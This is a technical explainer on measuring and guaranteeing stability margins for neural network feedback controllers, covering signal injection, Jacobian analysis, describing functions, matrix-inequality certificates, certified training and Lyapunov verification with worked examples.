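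Engineers can also measure the margins again on the real machine. They add a small test signal to the command on its way to the plant, and record the command just before and just after that point. At each frequency,

L = −(signal before) / (signal after)

Disturbances and sensor noise affect both recordings, so engineers correlate each recording with the test signal to average out anything unrelated to it, then divide one result by the other. Repeating this over a range of frequencies gives the measured Nyquist curve, from which they can calculate the gain, phase, delay and disk margins without a plant model.

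In the running example, a single slow test signal can reveal a wrong growth rate. At low frequencies L should be close to −2, but if the true growth rate is 1.5a, the measured value is −1.33. Engineers similarly measured the X-29's margins in flight, and Stein found the curves remarkably close to the one derived from Bode's integral.

Such a measurement would not have exposed the Gripen's rate limits, because the test signal is small. It also takes time, and the plasma may change while it runs. For the one-line loop with a growth rate of 84 per second, as in the NSTX-U design, ten cycles at the crossover frequency last about 0.4 seconds.

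## How can margins be measured on a neural network policy?

A linear loop responds in proportion to a test signal, so one small injected signal is enough to find its margins. A neural policy's response also depends on the size of the deviation, so its margin is incomplete without the operating point and deviation size to which it applies.

### A policy that saturates

Many neural policies pass their output through a function such as tanh, which keeps it within the actuator's limits. Take the running plant dx/dt = ax + u with the policy

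u = −M tanh(kx/M)

where M is the largest push and k is again 2a. Near zero this is almost exactly u = −kx, so every local margin equals the linear one, whatever the value of M.

At larger |x|, the limit M determines whether the state escapes. No push limited to M can hold the state once a|x| exceeds M. With tanh, the escape begins slightly earlier, at a|x| = 0.96M, because tanh never quite reaches its limit.

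The loop also becomes fragile well inside that boundary. From x = 0.9M/a, weakening the push by 6 per cent makes the state diverge, although the local gain margin allows a reduction of 50 per cent. A delay of 0.11/a also makes it diverge if no push is in transit when the run begins, although the local delay margin is 0.605/a.

Tokamak policies have such limits too. Xing and colleagues let their EXL-50U policy command at most 180 volts in either direction, and ended each training run once the plasma was 5 cm off target. A margin computed at the target would not account for either limit.

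### Differentiating the policy

The quickest way to get a margin requires the trained weights and a plant model:

1. Find the equilibrium of the closed loop. It may lie slightly off the target, because a trained network rarely outputs exactly the action that holds the plant there.
2. Compute the network's Jacobian at that point, which is the table of how much each output changes per unit change in each input. The software that trains networks can do this by automatic differentiation.
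3. Linearise the plant at the same point and treat the Jacobian as a linear controller.
4. Calculate the margins as for any linear loop.

Izzo, Tailor and Vasileiou (2018), in *On the stability analysis of deep neural network representations*, did this for 27 networks that steer a simulated quadcopter in a vertical plane. The networks had one to nine hidden layers and learned by imitating 11.8 million examples of optimal control, not by reinforcement learning. All 27 were stable at hover. To find the delay margins, Izzo and colleagues solved

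det(A_s + A_N e^(−λτ) − λI) = 0

Here A_s describes the plant and A_N describes the feedback through the network. The delay margin is the smallest τ at which a root λ reaches the imaginary axis, where oscillations stop decaying.

The margins ranged from 22 to 140 milliseconds. The three networks with a single hidden layer were the least accurate imitators, but they tolerated at least 134 milliseconds, while no deeper network tolerated more than 91. Among the deeper networks, the margins showed no clear relation to size or accuracy. A low training error doesn't imply a large margin, so an engineer has to calculate the margin for each trained network.

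Delays of this size occur in real hardware. *Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware* (2026) reports a 76-millisecond delay in the actuators of a cheap four-legged robot, compared with less than 5 milliseconds for the motors on research robots. A delay of 76 milliseconds would destabilise 22 of the 27 quadcopter networks.

#### Why the hover margin was not enough

Li, Öztürk and colleagues (2019), in *Aggressive Online Control of a Quadrotor via Deep Network Representations*, applied the same method to a network trained for fast manoeuvres and found a delay margin of 63.8 milliseconds at hover. They then simulated a complete manoeuvre with delays of 0, 18 and 36 milliseconds. Control worsened as the delay grew, and at 36 milliseconds, 56 per cent of the hover margin, the quadrotor could neither follow its trajectory nor hover at the end of it.

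Li and colleagues explain that the margin mostly describes hovering. The vehicle's failure to hover at the end is still striking, but it arrives there moving and tilted, so the linear model may not yet apply. Thrust saturation probably contributes to the failure, because the thrust on each side could vary only between 1.76 and 2.35 newtons.

#### Kinks, near-switching and memory

A policy has no Jacobian at a point where its slope jumps. Izzo and colleagues avoided this by using smooth activation functions. The common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, produces policies made of linear pieces, and the slope can jump where they meet. *Training Dynamics and Induced Preconditioning of ReLU Policy Gradient for Scalar LQR* (2026) studies a plant with one state, where a ReLU policy has one gain on each side of zero, and takes the worse of the two margins. Checking each piece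 separately is not enough for a plant with several states, because switching between pieces can destabilise the loop even if each piece is stable by itself.

Some policies have a slope, but it is very steep. When k is raised to 100a, the saturating policy nearly switches between full pushes in opposite directions, and its local delay margin is only 0.016/a. With a delay of 0.1/a, the linearised loop is unstable, but from a small deviation the actual state only swings within about 0.1M/a of zero. In the limit of pure switching, it stays bounded for delays up to 0.69/a. The local margin correctly predicts chatter, which wears out actuators, but it greatly underestimates the delay the loop can tolerate before control is lost.

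Training can discourage such steepness. *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026) penalises the size of the Jacobian and reports much weaker high-frequency signals in the resulting policies. On an unstable plant, training can reduce the steepness only so far, because k must stay above a.

A network with memory, or one that receives a window of past measurements, is a dynamic system. Suppose a policy responds only to the oldest measurement in its window, taken 0.7/a seconds ago, with a gain of 2a. Its derivative with respect to the newest measurement is zero. The derivatives over the window add up to 2a, the same gain as in the safe running example, but this loop is unstable because the delay exceeds 0.605/a. The engineer therefore has to pair each derivative with its delay. For a recurrent network, the engineer must also linearise how the memory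 updates and include that memory among the states of the loop.

#### What the Jacobian can prove

*Stochastic Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees for Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems* (2024) uses the Jacobian to prove local stability. The proof assumes that training brings the Jacobian close enough to the optimal linear gain. For a trained network and a known model, checking the linearised loop directly is simpler and more convincing.

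Other linear tools, such as the ν-gap, are harder to apply to neural policies. The ν-gap measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how different two linear plants are for the purposes of feedback control. If a linear controller stabilises one plant with a margin larger than the gap, it also stabilises the other. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation* (2026) notes that one cannot evaluate this margin simply by replacing the linear controller with a nonlinear network. The paper's ν-gap values therefore measure the distance between plant models and do not certify the neural policy.

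### Inserting a gain factor or a delay

An engineer who can run the loop can measure margins without the weights or a linear model. The engineer starts the system near equilibrium, multiplies each command by a factor g or delays it by τ seconds, and checks whether the state settles. The test is repeated with larger changes until the state no longer settles. A simulator must apply the actuator's limits after multiplying by g, or raising g would give the policy a stronger actuator than the real machine has.

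Shin, He and Tsourdos (2019), in *A Domain-Knowledge-Aided Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Flight Control Design*, tested a simulated missile autopilot this way. Their network does not move the fins directly. It sets the gains of a conventional three-loop autopilot according to flight conditions. They increased the gain before the actuator until the loop became unstable, then did the same with a delay. At the limiting delay Δt they read the frequency f of the oscillation from the response, and converted the delay to a phase margin:

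phase margin = 360 f Δt

The formula gives the correct 60 degrees for the linear running example, but it is less exact for a nonlinear loop because f can depend on the amplitude. At altitudes of 6, 8 and 10 km, Shin and colleagues found gain margins above 6 dB and phase margins above 45 degrees, which meet the usual design criteria. They searched only for the largest gain the loop tolerates, but a plant that is unstable without control also has a smallest tolerable gain.

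#### Estimating margins during training

Turchetta, Krause and Trimpe (2019), in *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization*, used such tests to choose a controller for a Furuta pendulum, an inverted pendulum on a motor-driven rotating arm. They searched for both good performance and a large margin using Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the trials so far and uses it to pick the next controller to try. The controller had only four linear gains, but the tests would work the same way on a network because they require no knowledge of the controller's internals.

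For each candidate, a binary search found the largest delay or the smallest gain factor at which the loop stayed stable. A trial lasted 5 seconds and counted as stable if, during the last second, the arm stayed within 8 degrees of its target and the pendulum within 4. The loop had to pass five trials at each setting.

The team trained five controllers by each method in simulation and ran each one five times on the real pendulum. Controllers chosen for performance alone failed in 80 per cent of runs, those chosen with the delay margin in 32 per cent, and those chosen with the lower gain margin in none. After the team added 2 grams to the pendulum, the failure rates were 100, 84 and 0 per cent, respectively.

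Turchetta and colleagues also trained directly on the hardware, where they estimated only the lower gain margin. With 9 grams added, the controller chosen for performance failed all five runs and the other failed none. The comparison covers only one controller per method, but the large differences suggest that even a rough margin estimate is worth having. They acknowledge that their estimates have no error bound.

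#### What a short test misses

An unstable loop can pass a simulation test if it diverges slowly enough. If the example plant has a = 3 per second and each 5-second run starts at a tenth of the allowed deviation, a run fails only if the deviation grows tenfold. The loop therefore passes with its gain reduced to 0.43 of nominal, although it is unstable below 0.5. Turchetta and colleagues consider slow divergence rare in practice, but they repeated promising cases with longer simulations and had to discard several controllers.

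Measuring how fast deviations decay gives more information than counting passes. In the running example the decay rate is (2g − 1)a, so two runs, at g = 1 and g = 0.75, are enough to show that it reaches zero at g = 0.5 without making the machine unstable. In more complicated loops the rate is seldom linear in g, so the engineer needs more runs and should not extrapolate as far.

Binary search is reliable only if a loop that fails at one delay also fails at every longer delay. Some loops lose stability and regain it as the delay grows, so a coarse search can skip an unstable range.

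Policies with several outputs need to be tested against gain changes in several channels at once. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) shows the standard calculation for classical controllers, which inserts a gain into one channel while the other loops stay closed. An engineer can do the same with a network's Jacobian, but this would miss weaknesses that appear only under combined changes, like the spinning satellite's. The structured singular value of the linearised loop would reveal them. With insertion tests alone, an engineer would have to try 4,096 combinations of raised and lowered gains at each size of change for a robot with 12 actuators.

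#### Newer measurements

Recent work has mostly added standardised tests and comparisons between algorithms. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani, 2025) tested four learning algorithms against a linear-quadratic controller with integral action. On a simulated pair of masses joined by a spring, the linear controller had a gain margin of 21 dB, a factor of 11. The learned policies had 1.4 to 2.9 dB, at most a factor of 1.4, so all would fail the 6 dB rule. But they tolerated longer delays, 0.25 to 0.52 seconds compared with 0.17 seconds for the linear controller.

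Agyei and colleagues also tested a simulated underwater vehicle, and the linear controller again had the largest margins in normal conditions. The ranking changed when they commanded a turn large enough to saturate the rudder and added fast dynamics that the design had left out. The linear controller's integrator kept accumulating error while the rudder was at its limit, and the loop oscillated without bound. A standard anti-windup correction would probably have helped. The learned policies stayed stable, but their gain margins fell from 13–16 dB to 3–8 dB.

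*On the Standard Performance Criteria for Applied Control Design* (2025) recommends the delay margin for testing nonlinear loops, because adding a delay is easier than adding a pure phase shift. It suggests a minimum delay margin of about 10 per cent of the loop's rise time. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Evaluation Suite for Robust Adaptive Quadcopter Control*, define the delay margin as the longest delay with which a quadcopter completes a trajectory while staying within a chosen distance of it. This definition covers large movements, but the result depends on the trajectory and the distance, so two margins are comparable only if both match.

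Many robot studies test a single delay and report the loss in performance. In *LoComposition* (2026), an extra 20 milliseconds raised the velocity error of one walking policy from 0.19 to 0.26, and that of another, which was more accurate without the delay, from 0.17 to 0.47. In one simulated run, the second policy tipped over only after about 5 seconds, so a shorter run would not have shown the fall. In *Homeward* (2026), the success rates of robot policies fell by 15 to 48 percentage points when their observations were 0.25 seconds old. These results show that delay matters, but measuring a margin would require finding the delay at which control fails.

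### Injecting sinusoids

A sinusoidal test shows how the policy's response changes with amplitude. The engineer can feed the network a sinusoid on a computer, without the plant, or inject one into the running loop and record the network's input and output. Correlating the output with a sine and a cosine of the same frequency extracts the component at that frequency. The ratio of this component's amplitude to the input's amplitude is the effective gain, and the shift between the two waves is the phase. Together, they form the describing function. The engineer multiplies it by the plant's frequency response to get a Nyquist curve for each amplitude, then reads the margins from the curves.

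For the saturating policy with k = 2a, the calculation gives:

| Amplitude of x | Effective gain | Tolerated loss of gain | Phase margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 2a | 50% | 60° |
| 0.5M/a | 1.62a | 38% | 52° |
| 0.9M/a | 1.20a | 17% | 34° |

The decline in effective gain is a warning that the Jacobian cannot give. But the effective gain falls to the stability limit, a, only at an amplitude of 1.16M/a, while the state already escapes at 0.96M/a. The estimate is too high because a sinusoid spends much of each cycle near zero, where the policy responds strongly, whereas the escaping state moves steadily outward. *Amplitude response and square wave describing functions* (2024) instead uses square waves, which stay at full amplitude. For this policy, they give the correct boundary of 0.96M/a.

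The sinusoidal method also ignores the other frequencies that a nonlinear policy produces. *Formalizing Neuromorphic Control Systems* (2025) applies the method to a controller that acts in pulses like a neuron, and therefore requires a plant that filters out the higher frequencies. *Nonlinear Bandwidth and Bode Diagrams based on Scaled Relative Graphs* (2025) offers a method without this approximation, but it covers all amplitudes at once unless the engineer restricts the inputs. Over all amplitudes, the gain of the saturating policy ranges from 2a down to zero. A controller with zero gain cannot stabilise an unstable plant, so a useful analysis has to include the amplitude limit.

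### Replacing the network with a polynomial

Another approach replaces the network with a simpler formula that stays accurate over a wider region than the Jacobian. *Closed-loop stability analysis of deep reinforcement learning controlled systems with experimental validation* (2024) approximates a trained policy by a polynomial with linear and quadratic terms, then analyses the closed loop with a Lyapunov function. The analysis also gives the ranges of the plant's physical parameters over which the policy should work. The policy was trained only in simulation, and hardware tests over a wide range of states and parameters agreed with the analysis.

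Such a proof applies to the polynomial, so it covers the network only if it also allows for the difference between them. For example, a least-squares quadratic fit to the saturating policy, over deviations up to 1.2M/a on either side of zero, gives u = −1.08ax, because the quadratic term vanishes by symmetry. With this formula, V = x² falls everywhere and the loop appears stable over the whole range, but the actual policy cannot bring the state back from beyond 0.96M/a. Hardware tests can reveal such an error if they include large enough deviations. A proof would need a bound on the fitting error at every state in the region. Certified disk margins, such as those of Junnarkar and colleagues, also require conditions that hold for the network itself.

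## Can a neural network controller be built or trained to have a guaranteed margin?

A margin at the equilibrium is fairly easy to arrange because it depends only on the network's slope there. *Stochastic Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees for Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems* adds a training penalty that pulls this slope towards an LQR gain. Guaranteeing a margin for larger deviations is harder because the proof has to cover everything the network does across that larger region.

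### Replacing each neuron with bounds

The main technique comes from robust control. A network consists of linear operations and activation functions such as tanh. The engineer gathers the activation functions in a separate block and treats them as uncertain, using only bounds that they obey. If v is the input of a tanh neuron and w its output, w has the same sign as v and is never larger in size, so

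w (v − w) ≥ 0

ReLU, like some other activation functions, satisfies a sector bound, which means its output always lies between zero and its input. A slope bound applies the same limit to changes, so when the input changes, the output changes in the same direction or not at all, and never by more than the input does. Proofs need the slope bound when the neurons' inputs are not zero at the equilibrium.

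The closed loop then has the form

dx/dt = A x + B w, v = C x + D w

where x contains the states of the plant and of any memory in the controller, and v and w list the inputs and outputs of all the neurons. The engineer looks for a Lyapunov function V = xᵀPx and a weight λ ≥ 0 for each neuron such that

dV/dt + 2 Σ λᵢ wᵢ (vᵢ − wᵢ) < 0

for all x and w that are not both zero, including combinations that the network never produces. In the real network every term of the sum is at least zero, so dV/dt must be negative. The left side is quadratic in x and w, so the condition is the same as a matrix inequality (a semicolon separates the two rows):

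[ AᵀP + PA, PB + CᵀΛ ; BᵀP + ΛC, ΛD + DᵀΛ − 2Λ ] ≺ 0

Here Λ is the diagonal matrix of the λs, and ≺ 0 means negative definite. For a fixed network, the inequality is linear in P and Λ, so standard solvers can search for a solution.

The saturating policy from the previous section, u = −M tanh(2ax/M), has a single neuron with input v = 2ax/M. The sector bound does not account for the steepness of tanh near zero, so it allows the neuron's output w to be zero for any v. When w is zero, there is no control input and the plant diverges. The inequality therefore has no solution, even though the real loop returns every state that starts within 0.96M/a of zero to zero.

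A narrower bound restores the guarantee. For |x| up to 0.5M/a, v stays between −1 and 1, and w is at least 0.76v. The effective gain then lies between 1.52a and 2a, so V = x² falls throughout this region, and the loop has a guaranteed margin of a 34 per cent loss of gain. This figure is exact, whereas the describing function approximation in the previous section gave 38 per cent. As the region grows towards 0.96M/a, the guaranteed margin shrinks to zero.

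With more neurons, the test becomes conservative even with local bounds, because it lets each neuron vary independently. For example, the two neurons in the policy u = −2ax + 2a(tanh x − tanh x) cancel, leaving u = −2ax. But the sector bound allows the first neuron to output x and the second to output zero, which leaves no control, so the test cannot certify the policy. A slope bound on the pair would rule this out, since it forces neurons with equal inputs to have equal outputs. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* contains a milder case, in which two neurons together act exactly like a linear gain. The matrix inequality bounds the control cost at 1.30 times the square of the starting state, while the true factor is 1.07.

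### Training with a required disk margin

To certify a margin, Junnarkar and colleagues add another uncertain block at the plant's input to represent the factor f from the definition of the disk margin. The block's input v_p and output w_p satisfy α²v_p² − w_p² ≥ 0 when summed over time. They add this expression, with its own weight, to the inequality that contains the neurons' terms. If that inequality has a solution, the loop is stable for every error in the disk of size α.

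Training a network to satisfy the inequality is harder than checking a fixed one, because the inequality multiplies the weights by P and Λ and is no longer linear when the weights can also vary. Junnarkar and colleagues test the network against the inequality after each reinforcement learning step, which changes the weights to raise the reward. If the network fails, they project it, meaning they replace it with a nearby network that passes, and then continue training. A change of variables makes most of the projection problem convex, so a solver can handle it.

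The method was tested in simulation on a cart carrying a flexible steel rod, which the controller had to bring to rest with little force. The network had 16 activation functions and two internal states. The required disk margin was 0.353, which guarantees at least 3 dB of gain margin and 20 degrees of phase margin. Under NASA's launch-vehicle guidance, margins this low are acceptable only for models with varied parameters.

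| Controller | Guaranteed disk margin | Reward (maximum 4,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Two unconstrained networks | none | about 3,000 each |
| Certified network | 0.353 | about 2,250 |
| Linear controller | 0.353 | about 1,500 |

The guarantee reduced the reward by about a quarter, which left the certified network halfway between the linear controller and the unconstrained ones. The linear controller was trained by the same procedure, so a different linear design might earn a reward above 1,500. Each reward is an average over three training runs.

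The proof covers a rigid rod, whose model has two states, but the networks trained on a flexible rod, whose model has four. The difference between the two models doesn't fit inside the disk, so the guarantee doesn't extend to the flexible rod. With the usual stiffness of steel, the published equations give a resonance near 244 radians per second, where the flexible plant responds about 30 times as strongly as the rigid one. The disk allows a factor of 1.43, which the flexible plant already exceeds at about 130 radians per second. The real loop may still be stable, because a controller for this cart needs little gain at such frequencies. A proof could use an error bound that grows with frequency, like the weight W in H-infinity design. A simpler option is to apply the same inequality to the flexible model, which is also linear.

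The proof also doesn't include the 20-newton limit on the force. Clipping a command to that limit reduces the effective gain, and the disk covers a reduction of up to 30 per cent, so the guarantee doesn't apply to commands above about 29 newtons.

In *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026) certify that the control loop for a nonlinear pendulum stays stable when the input gain is anywhere from 0.75 to 1.25 times nominal. Their proof includes the torque limit. The certified region has an area of 8.1 in units of angle times angular velocity, compared with 0.80 for a matrix inequality applied to the initial controller. Most of the improvement came from the method of proof. For the same controller and V, replacing the bounds on known nonlinearities with a computer search over states (the subject of the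 next section) enlarged the region from 0.80 to 6.0. In a second experiment, on the response to disturbances, the same replacement enlarged the certified region 51-fold.

This newer guarantee is narrower in that it covers only input errors within 25 per cent of the command at each instant. A delay breaks this limit whenever the command passes through zero, so the proof gives a gain margin but no phase or delay margin. The 2024 method limits only the total error over time, which allows for lags.

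### Limiting the network's gain

Another approach restricts training to a family of networks that are all stable. The simplest version uses the small-gain theorem. In *Stability-Certified Reinforcement Learning via Spectral Normalization*, Takase, Yoshikawa and colleagues (2020) rescale each weight matrix so that it amplifies its input by at most a chosen factor δ. Since tanh and ReLU never amplify their inputs, the gain of the whole network is at most the product of these factors. The loop is stable if this product times the plant's gain is below one.

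The plant must therefore have a finite gain by itself, which excludes every unstable plant, including the inverted pendulum and a vertically unstable plasma. Performance can suffer badly even when the plant is stable. In one simulated aircraft, the plant's gain was 30.8, so each of the network's three matrices could amplify its input by a factor of at most 0.31. The resulting policy could command at most 0.03 units per unit of deviation, and it performed poorly.

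Takase and colleagues got better results by rescaling only the hidden layers and checking the trained network afterwards with a matrix inequality. Smaller hidden weights keep the inputs to the tanh neurons in the small range where the local bounds are tight. On the aircraft and on a linearised pendulum, performance nearly matched that of ordinary training, and the certified regions were larger. The pendulum result holds only for the linear model, and some of the test runs started 180 degrees from upright, where a linear model no longer describes a pendulum.

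### Policies that react to surprises

Youla-type policies can handle unstable plants if the engineer already has a stabilising controller. The policy runs a model of the plant alongside the real one and compares the predicted measurements with the actual ones. A learned system, called the Youla parameter, receives only the difference and adds its output to the existing controller's command.

The sampled plant x⁺ = 1.5x + u shows why this is safe when the model is right. Let the existing controller be u = −x, and let the learned part add q times the latest surprise. With a correct model, the surprise is exactly the outside disturbance. The learned part cannot influence that disturbance, so it creates no new feedback loop and the system is stable for any q. If the true factor is 1.6 instead of 1.5, the surprise also contains a tenth of the previous state. This closes a loop, and the system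 becomes unstable when q reaches 4.

*React to Surprises* (Barbara, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a recurrent equilibrium network as the learned part. Every choice of weights in this type of network gives a stable system, with a gain limit if required, so ordinary gradient training works without a projection step. For a linear plant with a correct model, the Youla structure covers all controllers that achieve a strong form of stability, so in principle the guarantee does not reduce performance. With a nonlinear plant, incomplete measurements and unknown disturbances, the guarantee is weaker. Two runs from different starting states may never converge, but they stay within a distance of each other that depends on the size of the disturbance.

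On the plant from Doyle's LQG counterexample, the method produced policies that approached the optimal cost and stayed stable throughout training. A network that acted directly on the measurements sometimes looked stable over the 100-second training runs but diverged in longer ones. However, a policy close to the optimal one for this plant probably has similarly tiny margins. Stability by construction is guaranteed only for the model, so a margin has to come from an additional limit on the learned part.

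Another experiment used such a limit for a simulated cart and pole, where the pole's mass could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.35 kg. The limit was based on the small-gain theorem and a filter that allowed more gain at some frequencies than at others. Over the whole range of masses, the policy's cost came close to that of a fixed LQG controller designed with the mass known. A network that acted directly on the measurements performed much worse under a small-gain limit, because commands affect the measurements far more than they affect the surprises.

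These proofs require the existing controller to keep the loop stable whatever bounded signal the learned part adds. No controller can do this for all states when the plant is unstable and the actuator is limited, so a practical proof can cover only a region of states. *Parametrizations of All Stable Closed-loop Responses* (2024) notes that nonlinear Youla methods have never been widely used on real systems.

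### Separating magnitude from direction

*MAD* (Furieri, Shenoy and colleagues, 2025) describes policies that respond directly to the state, as ordinary reinforcement learning policies do. Each command is a magnitude times a direction. Any neural network can choose the direction from the current state, as long as its output never exceeds one in size. The magnitude comes from a stable system driven by the surprises, plus a term that depends on the starting state and fades with time. Since the direction cannot enlarge the command, the command fades to zero whenever the magnitude does.

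The plant must be stable without the policy, or an existing controller must have stabilised it. If the model is wrong, the gain of the magnitude system must be below

1 / (γ_Δ (γ_F + 1))

where γ_Δ is the gain of the model error and γ_F that of the plant. With a plant gain of 4 and an error gain of 0.1, the limit is 2.

Without a model, only the fading term remains. The policy is then stable for any stable plant, but it has little influence after the first part of a run, so the existing controller must handle later disturbances alone. In simulations of two vehicles swapping places through a narrow corridor, policies with and without a model performed about as well as an ordinary network. That task suits a fading command because most of the difficulty comes early. The guarantee doesn't cover collisions, which the training only penalised.

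### Imitating MPC with a bounded error

A network can also have the same guarantee as a model-predictive controller (MPC) by imitating it. This is usually done for speed, since evaluating a network takes much less time than solving an optimisation problem. Turan and Jäschke (2024), in *Closed-loop training of static output feedback neural network controllers for large systems*, point out that a suitable network can represent an explicit linear MPC law exactly. The same stability proof then applies to the network.

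For the sampled plant with |u| ≤ 1, the MPC law when control effort is not penalized is u = −1.5x, clipped at the limits. A network of two ReLU neurons reproduces this law. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* proves that the network outperforms every linear controller that never exceeds the limits. For starting states spread evenly between −1 and 1, the network's sum of squared deviations averages 0.36, compared with at least 0.42 for any such linear controller. But the network is a linear controller with clipping, which engineers use routinely, so the result shows the value of allowing saturation more than the value of neural networks. The paper leaves robustness margins as an open problem.

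For larger problems, the network usually has to approximate the control law. In this plant the command adds directly to the next state, so an error in the command acts like a disturbance. If the network is always within 0.2 of the clipped law, the guaranteed region shrinks from |x| < 2 to |x| < 1.6 and the state ends up within 0.2 of zero. The region shrank by the same amount under tube MPC for disturbances of that size. Real disturbances add to the network's error, so if they can reach 0.15, the error must stay below 0.05 to keep the same guarantee.

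The bound must hold at every state, so a small average error is not enough. Suppose the network copies the law perfectly except between 1.4 and 1.6, where it pushes 0.3 too weakly. The average error over the range from −2 to 2 is only 0.015, but a state that enters this interval never returns to zero because it keeps moving between 1.4 and 1.7. Turan and Jäschke likewise warn that a network that performs well on its training and validation data may control the plant badly.

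*Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) lists methods that certify a network by comparing it with a robust optimisation-based controller. They use mixed-integer programming, a form of optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers, which suits ReLU networks because each neuron is either on or off. The methods apply to the same class of plants as the original controller's proof. They lose some performance because that controller must be designed to withstand the network's error as well as real disturbances.

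Turan and Jäschke instead train their network directly on closed-loop performance and test it on a simulated distillation column with 50 states. They sample only the region where the column normally operates, because covering the whole state space would take too much computation. An error bound proved only in that region would guarantee stability only if the closed loop cannot leave it.

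## How is a neural network controller proved stable with a Lyapunov function?

The matrix inequalities in the previous section treat neurons as uncertain blocks, so they can fail to certify a loop that is stable. A more direct method uses the exact network and searches a region for any state at which a Lyapunov function V does not decrease. If a complete search finds no such state, V proves stability. The method works for nonlinear plants and limited actuators, and V can itself be a neural network. Its main drawback is computing time, which grows steeply with the number of state variables.

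The sampled plant x⁺ = 1.5x + u, with a push of at most 1 in either direction, is small enough to check by hand. The two-neuron network from the previous section, which applies u = −1.5x clipped at the limits, computes

u = 1 − ReLU(1.5x + 1) + ReLU(1.5x − 1)

With V = x², V falls whenever the next state is closer to zero than the current one. The next state is closer for every nonzero x between −2 and 2, but a verifier has to prove this from the network's weights alone.

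### The learner and the verifier

Most methods train the controller and V together in a loop called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis:

1. The learner samples states from the region and adjusts both networks to reduce a loss, which adds up the amounts by which V fails to fall at those states.
2. A fast search looks for further violations. It usually starts at random states and moves each one in the direction in which the violation grows.
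3. The violations it finds (the counterexamples) join the training set, and training resumes.
4. Once the fast search finds nothing, a verifier examines the whole region. It either proves that no violation exists or returns a suspect state, and the loop goes back to step 3.

Designers often choose a form of V that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere for any weights, so they only have to check that V decreases. In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) take the absolute difference between a network's output at x and at the target, and add a term that grows with distance from the target. The loss also needs a term that rewards a large certified region, because training can otherwise meet the condition trivially by shrinking that region to almost nothing.

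The first three steps cannot replace the fourth. Suppose training leaves a flaw in the two-neuron network's law, so that the push is only 0.2 instead of 1 when x is between 1.53 and 1.57. V still falls at every multiple of 0.1 from 0.1 to 1.9, so a test on that grid misses the flaw. But a run that starts at 1.8 moves to 1.7 and then to 1.55. There the push is too weak to stop x from jumping to 2.125, and the run never returns.

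A few hundred random samples would probably hit this flaw, because it takes up 1 per cent of the region. In eight dimensions, a flaw 1 per cent as wide as the region in every direction takes up only 10⁻¹⁶ of the volume. Searches that follow the gradient do far better than random sampling, but they can stall where the gradient is zero, and failing to find a flaw doesn't prove that none exists.

### Interval bounds by hand

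A verifier can cover infinitely many states at once by calculating with intervals instead of numbers. For all x from 1 to 1.2 in the example:

- the first neuron's output, 1.5x + 1, lies between 2.5 and 2.8;
- the second neuron's output, 1.5x − 1, lies between 0.5 and 0.8;
- u lies between 1 − 2.8 + 0.5 = −1.3 and 1 − 2.5 + 0.8 = −0.7;
- the next state, 1.5x + u, lies between 1.5 − 1.3 = 0.2 and 1.8 − 0.7 = 1.1.

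The upper bound of 1.1 is larger than the smallest starting state, 1, so the check is inconclusive. In fact u is exactly −1 throughout. The bounds are loose because interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as independent, although both receive the same x.

Halving the interval proves that V falls at every state from 1 to 1.2. For states from 1 to 1.1, the next state lies between 0.35 and 0.8, and for states from 1.1 to 1.2, it lies between 0.5 and 0.95. Branch and bound repeats this over the whole region, discarding each piece where the bounds prove that V falls and splitting the rest. The pieces must be tiny where V barely falls. At x = 1.98, near the edge of the region of attraction, a piece can be at most about 0.003 wide.

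### dReal, mixed-integer programming and bound propagation

Satisfiability solvers such as dReal apply interval arithmetic to general formulas, including those with sines and tanh. The user enters the negation of the desired property, for example "V does not fall at some state in this region". If dReal shows that no state satisfies this formula, the property holds throughout the region. Otherwise it returns a box of states, narrower than a set tolerance, that it could not rule out. The box may be a false alarm, so *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* samples states around it and keeps only those that violate the property. According to Yang and colleagues, these solvers perform poorly when the formula nests a controller, a plant and a Lyapunov network, and earlier work based on them produced only simple controllers.

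Mixed-integer programming gives each ReLU neuron a variable b, which is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. If the neuron's input v lies between L < 0 and U > 0, the constraints

z − s = v, 0 ≤ z ≤ U b, 0 ≤ s ≤ −L (1 − b), with b equal to 0 or 1

make z exactly the neuron's output. When b = 1, s is zero and z = v. When b = 0, z is zero. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, divide the region into cells and compute the largest possible change in V in each one. If it is negative in every cell, V falls throughout the region. This encoding is exact for the networks, but the plant's nonlinear equations have to be replaced by linear upper and lower bounds in each cell. Every neuron that can switch within a cell also doubles the number of on-off combinations, although the solver can usually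 rule out most of them without trying them.

Bound propagation carries linear functions of x through the network instead of fixed numbers. In the hand example, both neurons are on for every x from 1 to 1.2, so their outputs are exactly 1.5x + 1 and 1.5x − 1. The terms in x cancel, and u = −1. The next state lies between 0.5 and 0.8, so the piece passes without a split. If a neuron's input can have either sign, the method encloses its output between two lines. For an input v between −1 and 1, ReLU lies between 0 and (v + 1)/2. The gap between the lines makes the bounds looser, and splitting the region narrows the gap. The verifier α,β-CROWN combines bound propagation with branch and bound, and it processes many pieces in parallel on a graphics processor.

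### Why the origin is difficult

Close to zero, the two-neuron loop reaches its target in one step, but it is still hard to prove with interval arithmetic even that V decreases. On a piece from c to c + w, the method only bounds the next state between −1.5w and 1.5w, so the proof works only if w is less than two thirds of c. Pieces must therefore shrink in proportion to their distance from zero, and the proof always fails on a piece that contains zero. Linear bounds would solve the problem in this example. In general, however, the required decrease tends to zero at the target, where any slack in the bounds or rounding error is larger than the decrease.

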